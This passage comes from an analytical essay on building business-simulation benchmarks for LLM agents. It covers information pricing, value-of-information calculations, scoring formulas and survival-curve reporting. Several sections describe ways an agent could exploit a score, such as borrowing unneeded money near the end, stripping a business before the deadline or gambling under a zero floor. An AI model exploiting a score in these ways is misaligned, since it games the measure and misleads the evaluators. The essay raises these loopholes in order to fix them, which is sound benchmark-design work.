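That is a good starting rule, but hiding a fact can be realistic and still make no difference to the test. *Procedural Graphs* (2026), which uses EnterpriseArena to compare ways of guiding an agent, describes the lender's state with nine quantities: cash, gross loans, an allowance for loans that borrowers won't repay, interest due, principal due, unpaid bills, debt, equity raised and active borrowers. The solvency rule depends only on cash, and one tool call reveals the exact cash balance. The other eight quantities matter only if they help the agent predict its cash or its chances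 of raising more.

A builder can check whether hiding a quantity matters by writing two versions of a rule-based policy, one of which reads the quantity directly from the simulator. If that version does no better, either the quantity doesn't affect any useful decision or the policy uses it poorly. It's worth ruling out the second explanation before dropping the quantity.

The agent also needs a chance to learn a hidden fact while it can still use it. In *EcoGym*'s freelance economy, the agent can see its stress level but not the threshold beyond which stress sets off what *EcoGym* calls a "death spiral". An agent that finds the threshold by crossing it may not recover. Warning signs that grow stronger near the threshold would let a careful agent estimate it.

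Some hidden facts are about how the environment works rather than the firm's present condition. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, built a language-model planner that gathers observations to estimate both. Even with perfect accounts, the agent running the lender wouldn't know how likely its next equity round is to succeed. But it should know the rules of the test, including the solvency rule, the scoring and the price of each tool, because otherwise its score will partly reflect how well it guessed them.

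### The lender's four information tools

Each of EnterpriseArena's tools gives an imperfect view of the firm, for a different reason.

**The cash check** is exact and current, but it returns only one number, which can be the same for two lenders in very different positions. Suppose each has $10 million in cash, and that cash is falling by $1 million a month. One is making new loans that borrowers will repay with interest, while the other's borrowers have stopped paying. The first needs money for a while. The second needs much more, and its losses are also reducing its equity, which makes borrowing harder.

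The financial documents contain far more detail but can be out of date. The initial set, which Han and colleagues adapted from PayPal's annual filing, describes the firm at the start of the run. Old accounts make a declining firm look healthier than it is and a recovering one look worse.

Delays cause subtler errors when they differ between kinds of information. MerchantBench (Shi et al.) reports supplier events to the agent promptly but order outcomes late. Suppose a shop has steady sales and customers return 10% of orders, always 20 days after the sale. If the agent calculates the share of the past 30 days' orders that have been returned, it gets 3.3%, because only a third of them are at least 20 days old. To estimate the return rate correctly, it should include only those older orders.

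The market data is accurate up to the current month, but the agent has to guess what comes next and how market conditions affect the odds of getting funding. *Procedural Graphs* identifies three successive crises in the simulation and reports the share of runs that reach months 32, 59 and 112. An agent in month 25 might see credit tightening without knowing whether a crisis will follow.

**The cash-flow forecast** depends on the agent's own assumptions. The forecast's default lending rate is 6%, but the two market rates GPT-5.4 looked up in its first month added up to 2.05%. On $50 million of loans, 6% brings in $3 million a year and 2.05% brings in about $1 million. With the default growth rate of 0.89% a month, the forecast showed the loan book shrinking and cash building up, even though growth in lending had been draining the firm's cash.

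A forecast can help an agent reason, but it isn't an observation of the firm's state, as a cash check is. Builders can test whether a tool provides an observation by running it with identical inputs on a healthy firm and a failing one. If the results match, the tool is a calculator, and charging for it makes little sense because the model can do the arithmetic in its own reasoning for free. EnterpriseArena nevertheless charges $5,000 for a forecast, the same as for a cash check.

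### Noise and bias

None of the lender's tools is described as noisy, but a builder may want to add noise, for example to an estimate of how many borrowers will default. The simulator then needs a rule for repeated calls. If it draws fresh noise for each call, an agent can spend all 20 of the month's calls on the same estimate, at a cost of $100,000 in score, and average the results to cut the typical error by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. If the simulator ties the noise to the month, as the label-based random numbers described earlier would, every call that month returns the same reading, and the agent has to wait until the next month for a new one.

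Averaging doesn't remove bias, including that of FM-Bench's scouts. The social media feed in CEO-Bench is biased in a more realistic way. Chen and colleagues choose which customers' posts appear by giving extra weight to strong feelings, dissatisfaction, recent changes of mood, service problems, influence and account size. Suppose 20% of customers are unhappy and each is twice as likely to post as a happy customer. A third of the posts will then come from unhappy customers, however many the agent reads.

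This is a good kind of imperfect observation because the agent can correct for it. By comparing complaints with cancellations in the company database, the agent can learn how much the feed exaggerates. Without a second source, the bias would mostly test whether the agent is suspicious by default.

### Closing the books

Closing the books reconciles the lender's records but uses up the month's action. An agent that closes the books in month 30 cannot request funding until month 31, and the money would arrive between months 32 and 37.

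But the agent can avoid most of this conflict by closing the books whenever it doesn't need to raise money. The alternative in those months is to pass, which achieves nothing. Closing doesn't appear to have any other downside, because the score penalty applies to tool calls and closing is an action. The two finance professionals who played the simulation spent 94.3% of their actions on closing the books and 3.4% on funding requests. When they asked for money, their latest accounts would usually have been only a month old.

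In most months, an agent gives up almost nothing by using its slot to close the books, but in a few months it can give up a great deal. It gives up the most when it has neglected its accounts, is running short of cash and has to choose between checking the books and asking for money. To make the choice a real one every month, a builder has to give the slot other valuable uses. For the lender, these could include tightening credit standards or cutting costs.

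### Five ways to charge

| Way of charging | What the agent gives up | When the charge hardly matters | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on calls | Other calls in the same period or run | A good player needs fewer calls than the cap allows | 20 a month in EnterpriseArena; 30 a stop in FM-Bench |
| Money | Cash the business could use | The firm has become rich | Market research in CEO-Bench |
| Score penalty | Part of the final score | The penalty is tiny beside the score, or the run fails anyway | $5,000 a call in EnterpriseArena |
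| Simulated time | The chance to act sooner | Little happens during the wait | Vending-Bench 2; MerchantBench |
| Action slot | A move that would change the business | The agent has no better move to make | Book closing; product searches in *EcoGym* |

A monthly cap gives the agent no reason to save calls, because unused ones disappear. If calls were otherwise free, the agent might as well use all 20 every month. With a cap on the whole run instead, such as 132 calls for 132 months, the agent could check once a month throughout, or check less often in good times and save calls for a downturn. Information would then be a resource the agent has to allocate over the long term, which is closer to what these benchmarks are meant to test.

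CEO-Bench lets an agent query 19 database tables for free and take as many turns as it likes each week. The agent must pay cash to discover new customer groups or to learn more about a known one, and results about a known group arrive after a random delay.

The price of research matters less as the firm grows. Chen and colleagues' rough estimate of the highest possible final cash includes $1.5 million for finding customer groups and $1 million for studying them. The total is two and a half times the starting cash, so a new firm has to choose carefully. But it is only about 0.1% of the $2.16 billion in costs assumed for a firm serving the whole market. An agent that does well early can therefore almost ignore the price of research. This is realistic, but it makes the later months of a run a weaker test of how well the agent chooses what to find out.

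Even when queries are free, the agent may have to spend money to create the data it queries. Suppose $1,000 a day brings in four prospects on average through one advertising channel and three through another. The agent can compare their results with a free query, but it first has to advertise through both. If it tries each for 10 days, it spends $20,000, and the better channel will produce more prospects about 88% of the time.

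Chen and colleagues checked how well agents learned which advertising channel was best for each customer group by measuring the share of ad money that went to it. Random guessing would give 20%. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 did better than that, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 did worse, even though they had unlimited access to the database.

The rule-based baseline buys no market research, yet it finishes with more money than any agent. But it has the simulator's own table of advertising channels, so its result doesn't show that research is a waste of money. A fairer test would give the baseline only the public data and compare versions that do and don't buy research.

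In the three economies of *EcoGym*, agents use up a limited number of daily actions to get information. The vending agent has four actions a day, so a product search leaves three for buying stock and setting prices. Its daily financial report is free. The freelancer has five actions and can look for jobs through a free or a paid source. The content platform's operator has one action, which always changes the platform, and it sees the new state only after acting. To learn what a subsidy for creators does, for example, it has to give up a day's advertising or moderation.

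The harness also affects how much an agent pays for information. In *EcoGym*, the model sees only the last 128 steps, which is 32 days of vending at four actions a day. It can no longer see a product search from two months ago and may have to pay for it again. EnterpriseArena's notepad is free and doesn't count towards the cap, so an agent there can keep everything it learns, although the figures still go out of date.

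### What information is worth

Whether any of these prices is high depends on what the agent could gain. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, gave the standard definition in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. The value of information is the expected result of deciding after an observation, minus the expected result of deciding without it. If U is the outcome, *a* an action and *o* an observation,

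VOI = Σₒ P(o) · maxₐ E[U | a, o] − maxₐ E[U | a]

In the first term, the agent can choose a different action for each observation, while in the second it must choose the same action in all cases. If every observation would lead to the same action, the information is worth nothing, however accurate it is.

Suppose a firm has a 30% chance of being short of cash. If it is short and does nothing, it is ruined and loses 100. Raising money costs 10 and prevents ruin. Without more information, the firm's best choice is to raise money now, for a certain result of −10, because doing nothing has an expected result of −30. With perfect information, it would raise money only in the 30% of cases where it is short, for an expected result of −3, so perfect information is worth 7.

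Now suppose an audit is right 90% of the time, whether or not the firm is short of cash. There are two ways to lose:

- The audit warns of a shortage 34% of the time, made up of 27% real shortages and 7% false alarms. Raising money each time costs 3.4 on average.
- It misses a real shortage 3% of the time, which costs another 3.

The expected result is −6.4, so the audit is worth 3.6. If it cost 5, the firm should raise money without it.

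The value also depends on how worried the firm was beforehand:

| Chance of a shortage | Best result without the audit | Best result with it | Value of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5% | −5 | −1.9 | 3.1 |
| 10% | −10 | −2.8 | 7.2 |
| 30% | −10 | −6.4 | 3.6 |
| 50% | −10 | −10 | 0 |

The audit is most valuable when the chance of a shortage is 10%, where waiting and raising money are equally good. At 1%, even a warning raises the chance only to 8%, so the firm would still wait. At 50%, a reassuring audit lowers it only to 10%, where waiting is still no better than raising money. A grader therefore shouldn't treat a high number of tool calls as a sign of diligence, because a good player may check often when a decision is close and hardly at all otherwise.

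Delay can make the same audit harmful. Suppose the audit postpones the decision by a month, and a firm that is short of cash has a 20% chance of failing during that month. The expected losses are now:

- 6 from firms that fail during the audit (30% × 20% × 100)
- 2.16 from raising money after a correct warning (24% × 90% × 10)
- 2.4 from shortages that the audit misses (24% × 10% × 100)
- 0.7 from false alarms (70% × 10% × 10)

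The total is about 11.3, which is worse than the 10 it costs to raise money immediately. The audit is as accurate as before, but the firm shouldn't wait for it. With these numbers, the audit stops being worthwhile once the chance of failing during the month exceeds about 15%. A lender that closes its books every month would already have a recent audit when this choice came up.

Howard's example shows how much the value of two hidden facts can differ. A company bidding for a contract doesn't know its own cost, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Learning the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as learning the cost. A builder who assumed that a company would gain most from knowing its own cost might hide the wrong fact or charge the wrong amount for it.

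In a long run, an observation can also improve later decisions. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) writes V*(b) with a subscript *d* for the highest expected reward from belief *b* with *d* steps left. For a tool that costs *c* and leaves the month's action available, the agent should look if

Σₒ P(o | b) · V*(bₒ) − V*(b) > c

where *bₒ* is the belief after seeing *o*. Both values use the same number of remaining steps because looking doesn't advance the month. Book closing does, so the agent has to compare the expected reward from closing now and continuing well with the expected reward from requesting funds now and continuing well.

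Nobody is likely to calculate these values exactly for a full simulator. A builder can estimate them by saving the simulator's state, running a good rule-based policy from that point many times with and without the observation, and comparing the average results. The estimate will be too low if the policy doesn't use the information well.

### Whether the lender's price matters

EnterpriseArena's charge for tool calls is much too small to change what a good player does. The finance professionals averaged 0.2 calls a month, or about 26 over the full run, which cost roughly $0.13 million. Their average score was $152.2 million. If they had used all 2,640 calls the cap allows, they would have spent $13.2 million and still scored about $139 million.

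The penalty matters even less when the firm is in danger, because a bankrupt firm scores zero however many calls the agent made. If a firm would score $152 million by surviving, a $5,000 call pays for itself if it raises the chance of survival by 1 in 30,000. Almost any useful check of a struggling firm's finances should raise it by more than that.

The cap doesn't seem to have much effect either. Of the 11 models in the March 2026 version, DeepSeek-V3.1 made the most calls, averaging 4.8 a month out of the 20 allowed. A few months may have come closer to the cap.

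The professionals closed the books almost every month, so they already had accurate accounts and little reason to look elsewhere. The fact that they made few calls therefore does not show that the price deterred them.

The main drawback of gathering information is that it uses up an action slot, at least when the firm needs money. In the earlier rescue example, a firm with four months of cash had a 45% chance of saving itself by requesting funds every month. If it closed the books first, it would have three months left and a 30% chance. For a firm that would be worth $100 million if it survived, that 15-point drop lowers the expected value by $15 million, which is more than the penalty for using every tool call in the run.

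When the penalty for tool calls is very low, nobody can defend an agent that hardly looks at its finances as economising sensibly, so the failure is easier to interpret. But the low penalty also weakens the claim that EnterpriseArena tests whether agents can weigh tool calls against other resources. *Procedural Graphs* keeps the same penalty, so its scores have the same limitation.

### How models behave when looking is expensive

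*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests five models in a grid game where the agent has to collect three key fragments and leave through a door. The agent sees only a small area around itself, and what it sees may be wrong. It can scan a wider area for one step or measure nearby hidden cells, but either action uses a turn and some energy. Low energy makes movement less reliable and prevents special tiles from producing key fragments, so an agent that scans or measures too much can lose the game.

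Four of the models did most of their looking in the first few steps and then mainly moved. GPT-5 mini looked the most. On the largest grid, its wins took 42 steps on average, compared with 85 for GPT-5.2 and 53 and 73 for the two Gemini 3 models. The fifth model, Qwen3-235B without its reasoning mode, used up much of its energy early by interacting with things with unknown effects. It won 1 of its 150 games.

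Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that GPT-5 mini wandered less later because it looked around early. This is plausible, but each model's average step count includes only the games it won. If GPT-5 mini won mostly easy games, that would also lower its average. It won only 30% of games on the largest grid, compared with 38% for Gemini 3 Pro, although 50 games each are too few to establish which is better. Comparing step counts on games that both models won would be more convincing.

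They also varied the share of hidden cells while turning off the game's other complications. As the share rose, GPT-5 mini went from no measurements to an average of 2.6 per game, which suggests that it responded to how much was hidden. The effects on winning are much less certain. Each win rate comes from five games, so the estimate for a model with a true win rate of 50% would typically be off by about 22 percentage points. The finding that moderate noise sometimes helped could easily be due to chance.

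The experiment doesn't show how models respond to the amount of energy a scan uses. Scanning uses more energy after step 100, but winning games ended well before then on average, so most winners probably never faced the increase. The prompt also mentions that scanning uses energy but omits the amount. Models could work it out from the drop in their energy, but only after scanning once.

### Setting a price that changes behaviour

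A builder can find a suitable price by sweeping it, which means trying a range of prices and seeing how the best policy changes. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a lender develops a serious problem in 2% of months, and each month that the problem goes unnoticed costs $1 million. A check always finds it. If the agent checks every *n* months at a price of *c*, its average monthly cost is roughly

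c/n + 0.02 × $1,000,000 × (n − 1)/2

The first part is the cost of checking, and the second is the cost of discovering problems late, since a problem goes unnoticed for (n − 1)/2 months on average.

| Price of a check | Best interval | Checks in 132 months | Total paid for checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Every month | 132 | $0 |
| $5,000 | Every month | 132 | $0.66 million |
| $40,000 | Every 2 months | 66 | $2.64 million |
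| $100,000 | Every 3 months | 44 | $4.4 million |
| $250,000 | Every 5 months | 26 | $6.5 million |

Any price below $20,000 for a check lowers the score without changing the best policy. If the price is very high, the best policy is never to check, and the hidden state mostly adds luck. The useful prices are in between, where a good player has to decide when a check is worth paying for.

For a real simulator, the procedure is:

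1. Write several rule-based policies that differ in how often they look. Include one that never looks, one that always does, and one that looks more often when cash is falling. They should use only information that the agent can get.
2. Run them on the same set of world seeds and record both the result and the amount of information each policy used.
3. Find the best policy at each price, and choose a price in the range where its use of information changes.
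4. Run the language-model agent at that price, at zero and at a much higher price, and see whether its own use of information changes too.

The second step takes fewer runs if information carries a score penalty. The penalty doesn't affect the simulated firm, so the builder can run each policy once and then calculate its score for every penalty size. Deducting cash or time does affect the firm, so each amount needs new runs. For book closing, the builder could first allow the agent to close the books and request funds in the same month, then make closing take up one month's slot, and then two months' slots.

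The fourth step works only if the agent knows the price. The prompt Han and colleagues published includes the monthly cap but has only a placeholder for the tool descriptions, so it is unclear whether agents knew about the $5,000 penalty. Near the end of its run, GPT-5.4 wrote that the score rewarded revenue and cash, without mentioning tool calls.

Suppose the best rule goes from 132 checks to 26 as the price rises. If the agent is told the price each time and still makes the same number of checks, it isn't taking the price into account. If the best rule's number doesn't change either, the builder needs a wider range of prices before drawing any conclusion about the agent.

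## Scoring survival, solvency and growth

The $5,000 charge for a tool call is the smallest term in EnterpriseArena's score. The other terms, and the rule that gives a bankrupt firm a score of zero, have far more effect on which agent scores highest.

### When a firm counts as bankrupt

EnterpriseArena and CEO-Bench both end a run when cash falls below zero, but EnterpriseArena updates the lender's balance monthly, while CEO-Bench updates the software company's daily. A firm that pays its staff on the 5th and collects from customers on the 20th could dip below zero in between, which would end the run under a daily check but not under a monthly one.

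Vending-Bench 2 is more lenient, ending a run early only after more than ten consecutive days of unpaid fees. An agent that has spent all its cash on stock can therefore still recover by selling it. A builder who copies this rule should keep missed fees owed, or an agent could pay on one day in eleven and operate almost for free. Anthropic chose the stricter rule for a shop that its model Claude ran with Andon Labs' help. Claude was told in its prompt that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

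In OutfitterBench, a run ends when the shop can't make a required payment. Huang and colleagues let a shop that can't afford a refund or compensation draw up to 300 yuan of emergency credit, for a 25% fee. If the shop still can't pay, its score is minus the shortfall. A shop that is 40 yuan short scores −40, even if it owns 1,000 yuan of tents. None of the 14 model runs ended this way.

These rules all test whether a firm can pay its bills today, not whether it owns more than it owes. Suppose the lender has put everything into $65 million of sound loans and has no debt. If its cash drops to −$1, it scores zero, although a real lender in that position could probably sell some loans or borrow against them. If it instead has $5 million in cash, $60 million in loans and $80 million of debt, the run continues even though it owes $15 million more than it owns.

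To stop an agent from surviving on money it can never repay, a builder could add a balance-sheet rule, such as ending the run when debts exceed assets for three months in a row. But survival would then depend on how the simulator values doubtful loans, whereas a cash balance requires no valuation. The better compromise is probably to end a run when the agent runs out of cash and subtract debts from the final score.

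### What counts as value

Han and colleagues don't subtract debts. For a firm that survives, their formula is

Score = 5 × Rev + Cash − $5,000 × N

where Rev is revenue over the last 12 months, Cash is the final balance and N is the number of tool calls. The multiple of five comes from typical valuations of financial technology companies.

Cash contributes far more to this score than revenue does. The two finance professionals scored $152.2 million on average and finished with $136.7 million in cash. Allowing for their few tool calls, the revenue term contributed about $15.6 million, so the firm's yearly revenue was only about $3.1 million.

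Much of the cash came from outside the firm. The professionals raised an average of $76.0 million in debt and $131.1 million in equity. The formula doesn't deduct unpaid debt or the new investors' share of the firm, so every dollar the agent raises and still has at the end adds a dollar to the score.

The formula also leaves out loans, a lender's main asset. At the forecast tool's default rate of 6%, a dollar of lending adds 30 cents to the score through the revenue multiple but takes a dollar out of cash. Loans would have to earn 20% a year to offset the lost cash. The agent can't control lending, so this doesn't distort its decisions much, but the score ends up measuring how much money the agent raised and kept more than how well the firm grew.

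The formula rewards unnecessary borrowing in the closing months. An agent that requests $20 million of debt in month 126, with even odds of success, adds about $8.5 million to its expected score. The money would arrive by month 132 at the latest, and the score ignores whatever the firm still owes then. *Procedural Graphs* describes a version of the simulator that caps the size of each request, which limits this gain but doesn't remove it. Subtracting outstanding debt from the score would fix the problem for loans. For equity, the score could count only the original owners' share. If the firm began with 10.5 million shares and the agent sold another 10.5 million, that share would be half.

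CEO-Bench and Vending-Bench 2 both score agents by final cash alone. Epoch AI notes that Vending-Bench 2 simplified the original version's scoring to this one number, averaged over five runs. Final cash is easy to check, but it excludes the value of any stock left in the machine and of existing customers when the run ends.

OutfitterBench gives credit for what the shop owns:

S = C + L − Λ

C is cash, L is the resale value of the shop's equipment, and Λ is what it owes, including customers' deposits. Huang and colleagues report the change from the starting value of 3,397.06 yuan. The resale value of an item is

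0.55 × P × c × (1 − w)^0.65

where P is the purchase price, c is the item's condition and w is its wear. An unused 100-yuan tent is therefore worth 55 yuan, and an undamaged one with 30% wear is worth about 44.

| Benchmark | What the final score leaves out | What can raise the score near the end |
|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseArena | Loans to customers, the firm's debts, new investors' share | Raising money the firm doesn't need |
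| CEO-Bench | Customers and product quality | Cutting investment and running down the customer base |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Unsold stock | Selling out without restocking |
| OutfitterBench | Business after the season | Avoiding equipment purchases that can't pay for themselves in time |

### The last weeks of a run

An agent that knows the final date should stop investing some time before it. In CEO-Bench, customers pay about once every 30 days. If winning a customer costs $100 and the customer brings in $40 a month after expenses, the agent needs three payments to make a profit, so advertising in the last month lowers the score.

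The three best runs in Chen and colleagues' results ended very differently. GPT-5.6 Sol grew quickly, gradually wound the business down, had no customers left by day 420 and finished with $11.3 million. Claude Opus 4.8 built a large customer base, lost all of it partway through the run and finished with $2.4 million. Claude Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers into the final week and finished with $12.6 million. A buyer would get only cash from the first two companies, but the score does not distinguish them from the third.

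GPT-5.6 Sol's choice makes some sense, because a new customer on day 420 could make only two or three more payments. The deadline justifies Opus 4.8's choice much less, because around half the run was left and a new customer could have paid about eight times. Chen and colleagues describe Opus 4.8 as turning to "harvesting" after its early growth, which may have been a poor decision even for maximizing final cash.

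Adding a revenue multiple to the score, as EnterpriseArena does, could greatly overvalue a company's customer base. In a forecast Fable 5 wrote on day 469, its company had 7,061 customers due to pay about $1.18 million over the next 30 days, and the central scenario assumed that 85% would renew. That is about $1 million a month, or $12 million a year, which a multiple of five would value at $60 million, nearly five times the company's cash. But the same forecast expected a profit of only $8,500 that week, with 15% of customers leaving at each renewal, so a value of zero is much closer to the truth than $60 million.

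The forecast also included a cut in weekly operations spending from $35,000 in week 68 to $14,000 in week 71. Scoring agents on final cash rewards this cut, because the damage from worse service would mostly appear after day 500.

Huang and colleagues deal with a related problem by adding a settlement period. The agent makes its last decisions on day 200, and the simulator runs for 14 more days without it. During that time, customers return equipment, the shop pays for cleaning and refunds deposits, and nobody can start a new rental. The 15-yuan daily operating fee stops, but smaller holding costs continue.

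The settlement period matters because the final valuation excludes equipment still with a customer. If scoring happened on day 200, a tent due back the next morning would add nothing to the score, so a sensible agent would turn customers away in the final days. The extra two weeks let it keep renting until the end. It still has a reason to stop buying equipment earlier, because new equipment loses 45% of its price immediately. A 100-yuan item that earns 5 yuan a day after cleaning costs needs nine days of rentals to recover that loss, not counting wear. The rule-based policy in OutfitterBench stops restocking 30 days before the end.

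A settlement period should be long enough for the slowest existing commitment to finish. For the lender, that would be six months, so that pending funds can arrive. But a benchmark builder should first subtract debts from the score, or the extra months would just give the agent longer to borrow.

Subscription businesses are harder to score because they have no natural end. One option for CEO-Bench would be to run the simulator for another 90 days on the agent's final settings and score the cash at the end. This would reward agents whose companies still have profitable customers. Another option is to draw the final day at random from, say, 450 to 550, use the same day for every agent and tell them only the range. That weakens the incentive to strip the business before the run ends, but the score still leaves out the value of the business that remains.

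### A zero for failure

If bankrupt firms score zero, an agent's average score is its survival rate multiplied by the average value of its surviving firms. An agent whose firms nearly always survive with modest values can therefore get the same average as one whose firms rarely survive but sometimes do extremely well.

In the March 2026 version of EnterpriseArena, the ranking of two models depends on whether the average counts failed runs as zero or leaves them out. GLM-5 averaged $29.2 million over five runs, but only one firm survived, so that firm must have been worth about $146 million, close to the professionals' $152.2 million. Qwen3.5-9B averaged $78.8 million over five runs with four survivors, or about $98.5 million per surviving firm.

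I wouldn't conclude that GLM-5 is better at building a firm.

A single surviving run is very little evidence, and surviving runs are a selected group. An agent that takes bigger risks will tend to have fewer but richer surviving runs, and the average over them leaves out the runs that failed. That average is useful only when reported with the survival rate.

A floor of zero can also encourage gambling. For example, an agent in CEO-Bench with $50,000 left on day 450 might finish with $40,000 if it's careful. If it instead spends everything on a campaign with a 10% chance of reaching $1 million and a 90% chance of bankruptcy, its expected final cash is $100,000. Choosing each model's best run makes the gamble look even better, because there is a 27% chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

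### Surviving without growing

CEO-Bench's results show the opposite problem. Ranking models by survival would put Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 at the top because they avoided bankruptcy in every run, but all three lost most of the original $1 million each time. The best of Qwen's three runs finished with $365,346, and neither of the other two models finished a run with more than $76,000.

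Chen and colleagues' main ranking uses the final cash from each model's best run. Bankruptcies appear in the results table but don't affect a model's position if at least one run survives. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks second despite going bankrupt in two of its three runs. Fable 5 ranks first, and its average survival of 461.7 days implies that its one failed run ended on day 385.

OutfitterBench subtracts the starting value from the score, which makes losses easier to see. All 14 model runs survived, so a survival rate would have shown no difference between the models, but four of them lost money. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash finished an average of 573 yuan below where it started, while GPT 6.1 Sol finished 2,557 yuan above.

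### Survival curves

A survival curve shows the share of runs still going after each month, so it distinguishes a firm that fails in month 39 from one that fails in month 131. A survival rate treats the two the same.

The curve depends on the hazard, which is the chance that a run fails in a given month if it has lasted until then. If *nₜ* runs are still going at the start of month *t* and *dₜ* of them fail during it, the estimated hazard is *dₜ*/*nₜ*. The standard estimate of the curve, which the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, multiplies together the chances of getting through each month:

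S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), over all months *i* up to *t*

Consider five runs of the lender. Three fail in months 38, 43 and 55, and two reach the horizon at month 132.

| Month | Runs still going | Failures | Share surviving afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 5 | 1 | 80% |
| 43 | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 55 | 3 | 1 | 60% × 2/3 = 40% |
| 132 | 2 | 0 | 40% |

Statisticians call the last two runs censored. The firms lasted at least 132 months, but nobody knows how much longer they would have lasted. An average lifetime is therefore unavailable, and the usual substitute is the restricted mean, which is the average number of months survived up to the horizon. It equals the area under the curve:

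38 × 1 + 5 × 0.8 + 12 × 0.6 + 77 × 0.4 = 80 months

The simple average of the five numbers is also 80. If the three failures had come in months 120, 125 and 130, the survival rate would still be 40%, but the restricted mean would be about 128 months. Restricted means are comparable only between tests with the same horizon.

The Kaplan–Meier method becomes more useful when a run stops for an unrelated reason. Suppose a server fault ends one of the two successful runs at month 50. Counting it as a bankruptcy would cut the survival rate to 20%, and dropping it would give 25%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate counts the run as surviving for 50 months, then removes it from the group at risk. When one of the two remaining runs fails in month 55, the estimate falls from 60% to 30%. The estimate is reliable only if the interruption is unrelated to the firm's prospects. If a run stops because a struggling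 agent has used up its token budget, the method will make that agent look better than it is.

In the first version of EnterpriseArena, 16% of runs survived across all models. The revised study by Han and colleagues, with 23 models, reports 15.4%. Han and colleagues found that most failures came around months 40 to 60, so the monthly risk of failure (the hazard, *h*) isn't constant. If it were, (1 − *h*)¹³² = 0.16 would give an *h* of about 1.4% over the 132 months, and only about 15% of runs would fail between months 40 and 60. The revised survival rate gives almost the same hazard.

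*Procedural Graphs* has 50 test runs for each setup, enough to show roughly how the hazard changes. The figures below are average monthly hazards, calculated from its survival shares, between the starts of the three crises and the end of the run.

| Setup | Months 32 to 59 | Months 59 to 112 | Months 112 to 132 | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no guidance | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 44% |
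| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with graph guidance | 2.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 34% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no guidance | 3.2% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 26% |

Final survival rates alone don't show when firms failed. Most of Grok's failures came early, and the few firms that survived them were fairly safe afterwards. Gemini had a second cluster of failures near the end, when 6 of its 23 remaining firms failed, although that is too few to say much about why. Sonnet's hazard hardly changed over time.

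The early failures probably happen because agents that haven't raised money are running out of it by the first crisis anyway. That crisis is the mildest, with repayment rates falling from 98% to 90%, compared with 60% in the second crisis and 40% in the third.

*Procedural Graphs* also shows how a score can hide bankruptcies that a survival curve would reveal. Its score averages each firm's monthly valuation only up to the point where the run ends, so the months after a bankruptcy don't lower it. Gemini 3.5 Flash without guidance went bankrupt in all 50 runs and still scored $28.6 million. Averaging over the full 132 months, with zeros after failure, would give roughly $7 million. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, graph guidance raised survival from 44% to 58%, but the average score fell from $78.9 million to $70.4 million.

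### Outlasting the passive runway

A survival test is a poor measure of an agent's decisions if a firm can reach the horizon when the agent does nothing. Before they set the horizon, builders should run a do-nothing policy on many world seeds to measure how long firms survive.

Llama-3.3-70B raised no money for the lender and lasted 38 months on average, which gives a rough estimate of how long the lender survives without fundraising. In *Procedural Graphs*, Gemini 3.5 Flash without guidance also raised nothing and lasted 33.6 months. The 132-month horizon is three to four times as long, so an agent has to do something useful to reach it.

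If the test had ended at 24 months, GPT-5.4 would have survived with an excellent score, as its cash was still growing. The results would not have revealed the mistake that later bankrupted the firm.

In Huang and colleagues' OutfitterBench, a shop that rented nothing could nearly reach the end of the season. The shop starts with 3,000 yuan and pays 15 yuan a day in operating fees, so its starting cash would last exactly 200 days. The daily charge for holding equipment shortens that to about 195 days, or slightly less with storage costs. Selling a few tents would probably cover the remaining days, so it is not very surprising that all 14 model runs survived. The benchmark still separates the agents well by value.

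The passive runway can also be too short. If the lender started with two months of cash, its survival would depend mainly on whether the first funding request succeeded and how quickly the money arrived. With a good horizon, the do-nothing policy almost never survives to the end, and a competent rule-based policy usually does.

Knowing the runway also helps interpret the failures between months 40 and 60. Han and colleagues attribute them to agents failing to prepare for worse economic conditions. That may be right, but many of these agents had raised little or no money and were near the end of their runway anyway. Running the do-nothing policy in an economy without the downturn would show how many of the failures come from each cause.

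### What to report

A useful report starts with the survival curve, marks the passive runway on it, and gives the number of runs still going at several points. It then gives each surviving firm's change in value from the start, with cash, debt and other assets listed separately. It ends with a combined score over all runs and states the value assigned to failure.

For the two EnterpriseArena models, the main figures would be:

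| | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that survived | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Average months survived, up to the horizon | 117 | 69 |
| Average value among survivors | $98.5 million | $146 million |
| Average score, with failure worth zero | $78.8 million | $29.2 million |

Evaluations should report individual runs alongside these averages, because small inconsistencies are otherwise hard to resolve. Han and colleagues list the professionals' survival as 131 months instead of 132, presumably because they count from month 0. They also give Gemini-3.1-Pro a survival rate of 50%, which is impossible with five runs. The model's average and spread would fit two runs, one of which survived with about $52 million.

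The value of a failed firm is a judgement, so the builder should choose it before seeing the results and then check whether another value would change the ranking. GLM-5 would overtake Qwen3.5-9B only if a bankrupt lender were worth more than about $83 million, which is absurd, so that ranking doesn't depend on valuing failure at zero. The ranking of GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.7 Max in CEO-Bench depends more on the value chosen. With failure worth zero, Sol averages about $3.8 million and Qwen at most $0.37 million. Sol stays ahead unless each bankruptcy counts as a loss of more than $5.1 million, but an owner personally liable for the company's debts might reasonably set the loss that high.

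## Reference players and how current agents compare

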